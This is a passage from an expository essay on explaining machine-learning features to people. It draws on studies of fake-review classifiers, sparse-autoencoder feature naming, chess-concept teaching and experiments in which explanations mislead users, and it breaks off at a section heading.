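Someone who tosses a coin for each review has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5. A cautious judge can have a lower F1 while being right more often. Ott and colleagues asked three students to judge 160 reviews, half of them fake. One student called only 19 reviews fake and was right about 15 of them. This student had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.19, and so an F1 of 0.30, but judged 56.9% of all the reviews correctly.

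All three students called too few reviews fake. Psychologists call this common tendency truth bias, and language models can have it too. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that Grok-3, a model from that year, consistently defaulted to calling reviews real.

A judge with truth bias can raise F1 just by flagging more reviews as fake. Ott and colleagues combined the students' answers in two ways. When a review counted as fake only if at least two students said so, F1 was 0.36 and accuracy was 58.1%. When one student was enough, F1 rose to 0.61 but accuracy rose only to 60.6%. When half of the reviews are fake, flagging more of them raises accuracy only if most of the additional ones are fake, so the gains in accuracy are better evidence for the phenomena than any gain in F1.

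### Hotels in other cities

The test on Chicago reviews is partly circular. The 30 words were on the list because they were more common in either the fake or the genuine reviews of that collection. An accurate description of those words would help sort the same reviews even if that difference in frequency did not hold for other reviews.

Testing in other cities avoids some of this problem. Qu, Guo and Wang trained logistic regression classifiers on the Chicago reviews, using the words, the phenomena or both as features, and tested them on the reviews from the three other cities. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

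| Features | Accuracy | Fake reviews found | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0% | 59.6% | 11.7% |
| Phenomena | 71.7% | 85.8% | 42.5% |
| Both | 77.9% | 66.7% | 10.8% |

Qu, Guo and Wang conclude that the phenomena transfer better than the words. The classifier that used only the phenomena had a higher F1 (0.75 against 0.70) but was less accurate. It found most of the fakes because it flagged so many reviewers, including more than four in ten honest ones. A review site could not use it as it stands, though a stricter cut-off might have made it more accurate.

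The combination is more convincing. Using the phenomena together with the words caught more fakes than using the words alone, and wrongly flagged slightly fewer genuine reviews, so the phenomena must contain information that the words lack. The size of the gain is uncertain because the percentages are consistent with a test set of 480 reviews, in which case the combination would have classified 19 more reviews correctly.

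Word classifiers can still work in other cities, even though the word "Chicago" fails as a feature there. Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, trained a word classifier on reviews of Chicago hotels. It classified 79.9% of reviews correctly for New York hotels and 78.5% for Chicago restaurants, but only 55.0% for doctors, whose reviews share much less vocabulary with hotel reviews. Doctor reviews would therefore be a harder test of whether the phenomena describe fake reviews in general.

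### Three reasons for "Chicago"

A phenomenon can improve prediction without being the reason a word is predictive. "Chicago" could predict fake reviews for at least three reasons. Lai and colleagues think people who imagine a stay mention the city because they can't name specific places. Qu, Guo and Wang describe a habit of name-dropping hotels and cities. The way Ott and colleagues obtained the fake reviews could also explain it.

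Ott and colleagues paid crowdworkers one dollar each to write the fake reviews. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website and had to imagine working in its marketing department, with a boss who wanted a fake review that sounded real and praised the hotel. The instructions warned that poor work, including reviews of the wrong hotel, would be rejected, so workers had good reason to make clear which hotel they were reviewing. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, where guests post on the hotel's own page and have less need to name it. If this explains why "Chicago" predicts that a review is fake, the pattern is at least partly an artefact of how the reviews were collected.

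Classification tests can't distinguish between these reasons, because the same word would appear in the same reviews under all three. The test in other cities can't rule out the artefact either, since paid crowdworkers wrote those fakes too.

A designer could learn more by counting where "Chicago" appears in the reviews. Suppose that it appears in the hotel's name in 45 of 100 fake reviews and 20 of 100 genuine ones, and elsewhere, as in "back to Chicago", in about 20 of each. These invented numbers would suggest that fake reviews mention Chicago more often because their writers tend to give the hotel's full name, rather than because they fail to think of specific places. The designer still wouldn't know whether the writers did this on their own or because of their instructions. To find out, someone would have to pay new writers for fake reviews, warn only half of them about naming the wrong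 hotel, and compare how often each half gives the full name.

The patterns that mark fake reviews also depend on who wrote them. Ott and colleagues had found that fake reviews contain little spatial detail, which makes sense for writers who have never seen the hotel. Li and colleagues asked 14 hotel employees to write 280 fake reviews, praising their own hotel or criticising a competitor. Lack of spatial detail was not a reliable sign of fakes by these writers, who knew the business. A word classifier could tell employees' fakes from crowdworkers' fakes 76.2% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that exaggerated sentiment and overuse of "I" may be more general signs. The explanation "fake reviews name the city" is therefore too broad if researchers have seen this only in crowdworkers' fakes. It may not hold for fakes written by a hotel manager or a language model.

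The phenomenon also differs from what the classifier does. A classifier that treats each word separately responds to "Chicago" the same way in "the best pizza in Chicago" and in the name of a hotel. Telling the user that the model flagged the pizza review because the review names the hotel would mislead them about the model, even if name-dropping is common in fake reviews. Qu, Guo and Wang acknowledge that their method tests conjectures against the data and can't guarantee that the conjectures are faithful to the model.

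### Eight interviews

The revised paper adds interviews with eight people familiar with online hotel reviews. Each person judged four genuine and four fake reviews in each of two phases. They saw the classifier's answer for every review, and the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. In one phase the screen highlighted the predictive words, and in the other it also showed the phenomenon behind each one.

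All eight people were confused by the highlighted words alone. One said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted." They tried to work out a reason anyway and came up with different ones. When they couldn't think of any, they ignored the highlights or made up an explanation with no basis in the model. People in earlier studies reacted similarly to features without reasons.

With the phenomena, all eight began to think about patterns of writing instead of single words. Seven checked the phenomena against their own ideas about fake reviews and accepted only those that fitted. For example, one agreed that extreme superlatives were a bad sign but disagreed with some other patterns. Another said that an explanation increased confidence only when its reasoning made sense.

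Qu, Guo and Wang call this calibrated trust. It is better than accepting everything, but trust is calibrated only if people accept the right explanations, and the interviews did not test whether they did. The participants judged each phenomenon by their own rules of thumb, which are poor guides in this task. The students in the study by Ott and colleagues scored between 53% and 62%, and only one of them did significantly better than chance. They also barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If three such people each crossed out the phenomena that seemed wrong, they would probably produce three different lists.

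People who filter explanations this way are also likely to reject the unintuitive ones, which are the reason for providing explanations. Someone who already distrusts superlatives learns little from reading that they are a sign of a fake. They would learn more from reading that name-dropping is a sign too, but nothing they already believe supports that.

The interviews are useful evidence that people can understand the phenomena and argue with them, but they can't show how common these reactions are, because there were only eight participants and one researcher analysed the transcripts. A separate study of 220 people provides better evidence about performance. When working without the model's help, people who had seen the phenomena detected fakes better than those who had seen only the words.

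### Naming features inside a network

Qu, Guo and Wang's method requires a classifier with readable features, such as words. Other methods find predictive features inside a neural network and use a language model to name them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Each text's embedding has 1,536 numbers, which nobody can interpret directly.

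A sparse autoencoder makes a text's embedding more readable. This small network encodes each embedding with a set of units, only a few of which can be active at once, and then rebuilds the embedding from them. Because so few units are active for each text, each unit tends to stand for something recognisable, such as complaints about food safety. A regression then selects the units that best predict the outcome.

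To name a unit, Movva and colleagues showed GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, ten texts that activated the unit strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked what distinguished them. They repeated this to get several candidate names. A smaller model then marked which of 200 other texts matched each name, and they kept the name that best separated strong from weak activations.

This measures whether a name is faithful to its unit, and Movva and colleagues prove that a sufficiently faithful name must also be predictive. They define the separation of a unit as the difference in the average outcome between texts where it is active and texts where it isn't. The separation of a name is the same difference between texts that fit the name and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the two separations can differ by at most

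(1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the share of texts where the unit is inactive and the share that don't fit the name)

Here, precision is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the unit, and recall is the share of texts activating the unit that fit the name.

Suppose reviews that activate a unit are 30 percentage points more likely to be fake than reviews that don't, a separation of 0.30. Suppose also that the unit's name has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85, and that 90% of reviews neither activate the unit nor fit the name. The separations for the unit and the name can then differ by at most 0.15 / 0.90, or about 0.17, so the name's separation is at least 0.13.

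The guarantee is weak for most real features. In data on news headline clicks, the significant names that Movva and colleagues found had separations between 0.09 and 0.26. A possible loss of 0.17 would eliminate most of these separations.

Testing the names on new texts is therefore more informative. Movva and colleagues did this for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. A language model marked which held-out texts fitted each name, and 45 of their 60 names remained significant predictors. The counts for three other methods were 24, 23 and 20.

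A name can also clarify an ambiguous phrase. Earlier research found that the phrase "oil companies" was a sign of a speech by a Democrat, but did not show whether the speakers supported or opposed the companies. The corresponding name from Movva and colleagues is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

Some names are less helpful. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses such names to describe how the responses of different AI models differ. It lists one about responses that use punctuation marks at the end of a sentence, phrase or block of code beside much clearer ones, such as a polite offer of further help. Telling a user that punctuation had influenced a prediction would explain no more than showing them "fit" in red.

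These methods suit a different situation from the one Qu, Guo and Wang address. They build new features from the texts, so a shop that already has a word classifier can't use them to explain the classifier's weight for "Chicago". They are more useful when nobody yet knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Another option is to build the classifier from such features, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes for detecting text written by AI. The explanation can then refer to features the classifier uses, although their names may still be inaccurate.

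### A predictive name with the wrong reason

Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) show in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* that an accurate name for a feature can suggest a false reason. They ran the method by Movva and colleagues on speeches in Congress and found that "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker. The result was highly significant, and a reader might wrongly suppose that Republicans like formal language or value consensus.

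In fact the phrase speeds up routine business, which the majority party controls, and about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When Sengupta and colleagues accounted for the session, the phrase no longer predicted the speaker's party. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase indicated that the speaker was a Democrat.

The paper's own system, ExperiGen, found the error through follow-up questions. One language model proposes a hypothesis and another tests it with statistics. The first model then uses the results to refine the hypothesis or look for other explanations. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of those from ExperiGen, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods.

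Sengupta and colleagues also tried a version that accepted hypotheses if they predicted well enough, without statistical testing. On fake reviews from outside the training domain, its accuracy was 80.3% instead of 85.1%, and it found 5 statistically significant hypotheses instead of 16. This is a reason for caution about the conjecture-then-validate method, which also relies on predictive performance. That method generates its conjectures from a single prompt, with no follow-up questions.

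On the same task, the method by Movva and colleagues scored 60.6%, below the 69.4% of a language model given no hypotheses. This may be because the training sets had fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas Movva and colleagues used at least 8,800 for their real datasets. Sengupta and colleagues were also comparing that method with their own system.

Follow-up questions help only if the data contain the answer. ExperiGen could check the majority party because the records included the session. The Chicago collection has no fake reviews by crowdworkers who could choose which hotel to write about, so follow-up questions can't show how the instructions affected the reviews.

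A language model's explanation of why a word is predictive also can't be checked against a known answer. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial datasets whose causes are known to the evaluator but hidden from the method being tested. It also warns that a hypothesis can involve the right variables and still be wrong about the conditions, direction or size of the effect. A designer could test a language model this way before trusting its reasons, for example by planting a made-up habit in some of the reviews and checking whether the model describes it correctly.

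An explanation of a real feature should include only what someone has checked. For the word "Chicago", a designer could write, "In our training data, people paid to invent a hotel stay mentioned the city more often than real guests did." Anyone with the data can confirm this by counting. The sentence also shows users who wrote the fake reviews, and it leaves open whether those writers mentioned the city because they lacked details or because they were just following instructions.

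## Teaching people to use the feature without the model

A person who understands why a feature is predictive should be able to use it without the model. This ability is useful because many people read reviews on sites that don't flag fake ones. It is also better evidence of understanding than correct answers given with the model's prediction on the screen.

If a classifier labels 86% of hotel reviews correctly, someone who copies every prediction will also be right 86% of the time, without having read any explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises this objection to several experiments on incorrect explanations, where changes in people's accuracy while working with an AI could reflect trust or reliance instead of comprehension. When people don't see the prediction, they have to use what they have learned.

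An unaided test can still mislead about whether people understand a feature. Someone may do well on Chicago reviews by memorising that "Chicago" means fake, without knowing why the word is predictive. Even people who know exactly why may do much worse than the classifier, which adds up far more small weights than a reader could keep in mind.

### Tutorials from a fake-review classifier

Lai and colleagues tested whether people could learn from their word classifier before judging reviews themselves. They divided 480 US crowdworkers into six groups of 80. Five groups took a short tutorial, and then everyone judged 20 reviews without help.

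One tutorial gave six guidelines on how fake reviews differ from genuine ones. Participants could move on after 30 seconds. Three other tutorials each showed ten reviews from the training data. Participants first guessed whether each review was fake, then saw the correct answer and the classifier's prediction. The ten most important words were red if they suggested a fake review and green if they suggested a genuine one.

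These three tutorials differed in how a program chose the reviews. One chose them at random, and another, SP-LIME, chose reviews that together covered as many important words as possible. The third used spaced repetition, because people remember things better when they meet them again after a gap. It counted a word only if the word appeared in two reviews at least three places apart. The fifth tutorial showed the guidelines before and after the spaced-repetition reviews.

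Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, gives the results for each group.

| Tutorial | Accuracy without help | Found the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Random reviews | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| SP-LIME reviews | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Spaced-repetition reviews | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Guidelines and spaced repetition | 59.2% | 90.0% |

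Only the guidelines and the random reviews led to significantly higher accuracy than no tutorial, by about six percentage points. The tutorials did not differ significantly from one another, so the more elaborate ways of choosing reviews had no visible benefit. Participants gave the random reviews the lowest rating but were most accurate after seeing them, so their opinions were a poor guide to what they had learned.

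### Adding help on the screen

In a second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then judged 20 reviews with different amounts of help.

| Help while judging | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Important words in one colour | 57.8% |
| Important words in red and green | 70.7% |
| Red and green words, prediction | 72.3% |
| Red and green words, prediction, guidelines | 70.5% |
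| All of these and the classifier's accuracy | 74.0% |

Highlighting the words in a single colour did not help. Accuracy rose by ten points when the colours also showed which label each word favoured, but participants could have counted the colours without understanding the words any better. In one example from Lai and colleagues, seven of the ten highlighted words are red, the colour for "fake", and the review is fake.

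The last group knew the classifier's prediction and its accuracy, which was about 86%. They would have scored higher by accepting every prediction, so their score of 74.0% also reflects how often they overruled the classifier.

A third experiment tested whether training helps people who are already shown words highlighted in colour. With highlights from the word classifier, the spaced-repetition tutorial raised accuracy from 64.1% to 72.8%. With highlights selected by applying LIME to BERT, a more accurate neural network, the tutorial raised accuracy from 59.2% to 64.9%. Lai and colleagues conclude that a simpler model can be more useful for explanation even if it predicts less well.

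The same kind of tutorial had raised unaided accuracy by only 3.3 points, which was not significant. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it suggests that the tutorial taught people more about reading the display than about recognising a fake.

Lai and colleagues also counted the participants who beat the classifier on their 20 reviews. Without help, 2 of 480 did, compared with 26 of the 320 who saw red and green words in the second experiment. They take this as a sign that people and AI together could outperform AI alone, but luck could explain the result. If everyone had a 72% chance of judging each review correctly, whether or not the classifier got it right, about 9% would beat the classifier over 20 reviews, close to the 8.1% who did.

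### Rules without reasons

Before these experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud while using the tutorials. Twelve saw reviews with coloured words, and all were confused about why those words mattered. They made up reasons to help themselves remember. Seven of them relied on memorising words or matching patterns, including one who recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive."

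All eight students who saw the guidelines remembered and applied a couple of them. But none of the six guidelines mentions the names of hotels or cities, so even students with both kinds of tutorial had no explanation of why "Chicago" was predictive. This may be why adding the guidelines to the highlighted reviews made no clear difference in the first experiment.

One of the language phenomena in the later work on hotel reviews, name-dropping, does cover the word "Chicago". Qu and colleagues report in their later paper that, in the 220-person study by Qu, Arguello and Wang (2025), crowdworkers who were shown such phenomena detected fakes without the model's help significantly better than those who saw only the predictive words.

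This is the most direct evidence that a reason helps people use an unintuitive feature on their own. But the later paper's summary of the study gives neither group's accuracy, so the benefit could be as small as that of the earlier tutorials. The summary also doesn't mention an untrained group or specify whether participants could still see the phenomena while judging. If they could, the result shows that people can apply a written reason, but not that they remember it.

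### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess ideas that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, had learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero became much stronger than any person, and its moves can be as puzzling as the word "fit". In one position, most players would capture a piece with a rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to prepare a regrouping on the other side of the board.

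To find the concepts behind such moves, Schut and colleagues compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers searched for another list, *v*, that gave the preferred sequence at least as high a score as the rejected one at every step:

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

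The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Many lists can satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose absolute values had the smallest sum. Choosing a list this way tends to make most of its numbers zero. The researchers treated each chosen list as a possible concept. For some concepts they reversed the inequality, because a good plan can also work by avoiding something.

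Schut and colleagues eliminated 97.6% of these concepts by testing whether they could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version. They trained the earlier version on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose the final version's move more often in other positions of the same kind.

The researchers then removed concepts that might already be familiar from human chess. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and tried to reconstruct each concept from the patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero patterns reconstructed it more accurately, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 initial concepts would pass both tests.

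Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions illustrating the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. Their comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans, which often used familiar ideas in ways that went against traditional chess principles.

The experiment had no control group, so the improvement may partly come from practice with the puzzles or a general sense of AlphaZero's style. The earlier version of AlphaZero improved even when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, though by less than when it trained on positions chosen for the concept. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions as a control, but with only four people, a comparison between two pairs would have shown little.

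The grandmasters learned from examples, without being told the reason. Schut and colleagues chose them partly because players that strong can work out the general idea. The students who memorised "Chicago" had far less knowledge to draw on. Examples may therefore be enough for specialists, but most other people will need to be told the reason.

### Learning from a wrong explanation

People can also learn from a false explanation, as in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment on architectural styles. Participants classified six buildings alone as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, then twelve with the help assigned to their group, and finally six more alone. The AI's answers were always correct. The incorrect explanations described features of the wrong style but mentioned only things visible in the picture, so participants could not tell they were wrong just by looking at the building.

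After the final test, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions for correctness, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. The change in the table is the difference in percentage points between the first and last tests.

| Help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
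| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Answer, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Answer, incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

All three groups with AI help did much worse once it was gone, so their scores during the main task greatly overstated what they had learned.

The evidence that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task is weaker than the abstract suggests, though *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* repeats the claim. In the final test, people who had received incorrect explanations scored nine points below those who had received correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). A gap of about seven points already existed in the first test, before anyone received help. Both groups improved by similar amounts.

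The evidence of harm is clearer in people's descriptions of the styles. People who had received incorrect explanations wrote significantly worse descriptions than people who had seen only the answers. Their descriptions were also worse on average than those of people who had received correct explanations, but this difference could be chance. During the main task, people given incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than people given correct ones, even though the AI's answers were always right.

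Correct explanations didn't clearly teach people more than the answers alone, either. The twelve answers served as labels for the pictures, so people may have learned from the pictures themselves. This would also explain how someone could get better at the task while learning a false account of it. They might recognise an Art Deco building by its overall look and still describe the style wrongly.

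Similarly, someone who learned a wrong reason for "Chicago" could do as well on Chicago reviews as someone who learned the right one.

Participants in the architecture experiment saw the answer and the explanation together, so they could get the right answer without thinking about the explanation. Leaving out the answer may help people learn. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) reports an experiment with 221 people in which those who saw only the AI's explanation scored 0.342 on a measure of learning, and those who received minimal feedback scored 0.138. People whose feedback included an explanation scored 0.320, about as well as the explanation-only group. A replication with 270 people supported these conclusions. A designer could therefore show the relevant words and the reason, ask the learner to judge the review, and only then reveal the answer.

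### When teaching is worth the cost

The best tutorials by Lai and colleagues raised people's accuracy by about six percentage points, or one extra correct judgement for every 17 reviews. A traveller who reads ten reviews before an annual holiday would judge one more review correctly about every two years. A moderator who checks 200 reviews a day would get about 12 more right each day. But the moderator's employer could use the classifier, which would get about 63 more right each day than an untrained person.

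Teaching is therefore most useful to people who make many judgements and can't use the model. It may also be worthwhile if one easily remembered rule provides most of the benefit. A returns clerk can learn in a sentence why customers mention fit. Students in the think-aloud study, however, complained that six guidelines about fake reviews were too many to remember. They wanted to see the list while judging, which would be an easy improvement. Lai and colleagues later let some participants consult the list, but only alongside the classifier's prediction, so they didn't test how much it helps people judging without the classifier.

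A rule that predicts well may be dangerous to teach. If doctors learned from the pneumonia data that asthma lowers the risk of death, they might send asthma patients home. A hospital can correct the weight in its model for all patients at once, but it can't directly change what each doctor remembers.

Rules for spotting fake reviews may also go out of date because people who write fake reviews can learn them too. Qu and colleagues warn that others could use the phenomena they report to write more convincing fakes. If a review site publishes a tip that fakes tend to give the hotel's full name, dishonest writers can leave it out. Honest reviews would then make up a larger share of those that give the full name and so look suspicious.

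People working alone may not notice the change, because they rarely find out which reviews were fake. Whoever teaches the rule should keep testing it on newly labelled reviews and tell people when it stops working. Chess concepts don't have this problem, because the game's rules don't change and a strong program can check whether a move is good.

Knowing the reason for a rule may also help people see where it doesn't apply. Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel may be part of a specific comparison. A person could recognise this, but a word classifier would miss it, and so could someone who had learned the word without the reason. Their experiments could not test this because the tutorials and the test used reviews of the same Chicago hotels. A better test would teach one group the word and another the reason, then ask both to judge reviews of New York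 hotels.

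## How explanations mislead

An explanation can be accurate and still leave people with a false belief. A shop owner who learns that "fit" is a sign of a bad review may ask customers to avoid the word, hoping for better reviews. A screen full of correct statistics can make a poor model look thorough. A false explanation can also be as convincing as a true one if it is written fluently.

### Reading a prediction as a cause

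A feature can predict an outcome even if changing the feature would not change the outcome. Statisticians write P(*y*|*x*) for the probability of the outcome *y* among cases where the feature *x* is present, and P(*y*|do(*x*)) for the probability of *y* if someone makes *x* present in every case.

In the earlier invented example, a shop has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and P(negative|"fit") is 70%. If the shop added "fit" to every review, customers' opinions wouldn't change, so P(negative|do("fit")) would be 50%, the share of all reviews that are negative. The classifier's scores would still fall, because the word has a negative weight. An explanation of those scores can be correct but useless to a shop that wants happier customers.

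Here the outcome leads to the feature, since customers mention fit because something didn't fit. In other cases a third factor leads to both. Suppose half of all employees work in offices, where 60% of people earn at least £30,000, compared with 30% elsewhere. Keeping a plant at work makes no difference to anyone's pay, but 50% of office workers have one and only 10% of other workers do. The formulas for the two probabilities differ only in how they weight the type of workplace, *z*:

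P(*y*|*x*) = sum over *z* of P(*y*|*x*, *z*) × P(*z*|*x*)

P(*y*|do(*x*)) = sum over *z* of P(*y*|*x*, *z*) × P(*z*)

The first formula uses the mix of workplaces among plant owners, five-sixths of whom work in offices, and gives 0.60 × 5/6 + 0.30 × 1/6, or 55%. The second uses the mix among all employees, because if everyone received a plant, every employee would be an owner. It gives 0.60 × 1/2 + 0.30 × 1/2, or 45%.

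| Share earning at least £30,000 | With a plant | Without a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Employees as they are | 55% | 41% |
| If someone handed out or removed all the plants | 45% | 45% |

The second formula gives the right answer here because only the type of workplace affects both plants and pay. With real data, we can rarely be sure that nothing else affects both.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's output. For example, a model trained without data on workplaces could use plant ownership to predict pay. A counterfactual explanation might then be that the model would have predicted a higher salary if the employee had owned a plant. The explanation would be true, but buying a plant would not raise anyone's salary. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) warns that such explanations can lead people to make changes that have no effect in the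 real world.

The problem also affects explanations that aren't counterfactual. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that changing one input and measuring the change in the output captures only an association. They work out when the result also indicates a direct cause, and note that features missing from the data limit this causal interpretation.

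Researchers also misread feature-importance scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists published claims that these scores can't support without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature with a higher score matters more to the phenomenon being predicted, but the score describes only the model.

### Office plants and penthouses

Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments, with 364 people in total, to test whether explanations encourage this mistake (*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*). In the first, 93 people considered how a friend called Tom could raise his salary, and judged nine factors. Some could plausibly affect pay, such as an advanced degree. Others seemed irrelevant, such as an office plant, or were more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one, such as renting a penthouse.

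One group only judged the factors. A second group also read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group read the same prediction with a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more. They also rated whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary, and Tešić and Hahn used these recommendations to measure causal beliefs. The two ratings can differ widely because a factor can predict a high salary without causing it. Living in a penthouse suggests that someone earns a lot, for example, but moving into one is unlikely to raise Tom's salary.

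Seeing the prediction changed people's expectations but had no clear effect on their recommendations (p = 0.74). Adding the explanations had no clear further effect on expectations but made people significantly more willing to recommend the factors (p < 0.001). So the explanations made people more inclined to tell Tom to buy an office plant, and did not just persuade them that plants were a better predictor than they had thought.

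The explanations had no significant effect on recommendations for the degree or for the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already considered good ways to raise pay. The effect came from the other seven factors. This is a problem for unintuitive features, because people seem most likely to gain a false causal belief about a feature when they had no prior causal belief about it. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for topics that people know less about than salaries.

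The effect was small, with participants' group accounting for about 3% of the variation in their answers. The set-up may also have encouraged the effect, because participants read that they had found the AI system while looking for ways to help Tom, which gave them some reason to treat its explanations as advice. But many real users are in the same position, such as someone who has just been refused a loan and wants to know what to change.

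### Warning people about correlation

The second experiment, with 271 people, added a note for half of each group. In the explanation group, these participants read that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher pay does not necessarily cause it, and that the explanations described these correlations. Participants saw the note at the start and again before the questions.

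Without the note, the explanations again made people more willing to recommend the factors. The note significantly lowered recommendations among people who saw explanations (p = 0.01), so that they no longer clearly differed from people who saw only the prediction. It had no significant effect on any other measure or group.

Such a note is easy to add, but it may not remove the whole error. In this experiment, it lowered people's willingness to recommend the factors to about the level of people who saw the prediction without explanations or a note. That level may itself have been too high, because those people were also more willing to recommend the factors than people who had heard nothing about AI (p = 0.02).

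It also didn't explain why an office plant would predict a higher salary. Xuan and colleagues cite research on correcting misconceptions, which finds that people revise a false belief more readily if they learn both why it is wrong and what to believe instead. For "fit", a designer could write, "Customers mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit. Discouraging the word won't make the parts fit better." This explains both why the word is predictive and which way cause and effect run. It should work better than a general note, but neither experiment by Tešić and Hahn tested this kind of reason.

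The designer has to know the direction first. For asthma and pneumonia, it took doctors who knew about the intensive care.

### Trust from irrelevant detail

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) deliberately built a bad model that uses only race and gender to predict whether a candidate will pass the bar exam, which most US lawyers must take. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass.

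The model is 93.7% accurate on data from about 20,000 candidates, but predicting that everyone would pass would be 94.8% accurate. The model therefore makes 11 more errors per 1,000 candidates than that simple rule. The two differ only in their predictions for Black men. For every 1,000 candidates, 11 more Black men must have passed than failed, so the model is wrong about most of the people it predicts will fail.

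Each of 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass, with the model's prediction on the screen. One group also saw the candidate's profile and some background, including the name of the prestigious university that had developed the model. A second group saw all of this plus figures on the model's accuracy. A third saw everything the second group saw, plus short profiles of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others. The information was correct, but it did not help people judge whether the model was fair or any good.

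People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also wrongly followed it more often, in 89.3% of errors compared with 75.3%. Their average trust rating was 25.3, significantly above the first group's 16.8. The second group's rating of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either.

The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 and the other two groups at 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly on three other questions, about gender, bias in general and ethics. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

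Correll and colleagues conclude that more explanatory detail produces more unwarranted trust. Their evidence about agreement with the model comes entirely from the last step, when two kinds of panel appeared together, so either could have caused the effect. The profiles of similar candidates included their real exam results, which are sensible evidence about whether someone will pass but not about the model. Some participants may have agreed with the model because these results supported its prediction.

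The experiment also didn't test how people react to a surprising feature. Race and gender were in each candidate's profile, but nothing on the screen marked them as the features the model used. The researchers left out feature-importance scores because these would have revealed the problem. The experiment therefore tested concealment, and listing the model's two features would probably have been the best protection against it. Even a feature that makes no sense to users can be worth showing, because hiding it also hides any artefact or discrimination behind it.

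A designer can test each panel of an explanation by asking whether it would look different if the model were worse. A chart of a candidate's grades would look the same beside a model that used only shoe size, so it can't be evidence that the model is good. An accuracy figure would change with the model, but readers also need to see the accuracy of a simple rule, such as passing everyone, to interpret it.

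*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant detail can change what people choose. Fifty people picked a route on a map that showed each route's travel time. They then saw a recommendation, typically for a slower route, and could change their minds. One artificial adviser gave a long, truthful account of general matters such as topography and traffic signals. Another compared its recommendation only with routes that were even slower. Each of these advisers changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. At the end, 40% of participants chose the long-winded adviser as the one they would install in their car.

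The researchers then tried a plain table that ranked the routes by speed, with the same kind of bad recommendation but no explanation. The table changed people's choices only 10.7% of the time. The researchers advise designers to include only relevant information and to let users make comparisons for themselves. The table differed from the other advisers in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out irrelevant detail.

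### A fluent false reason

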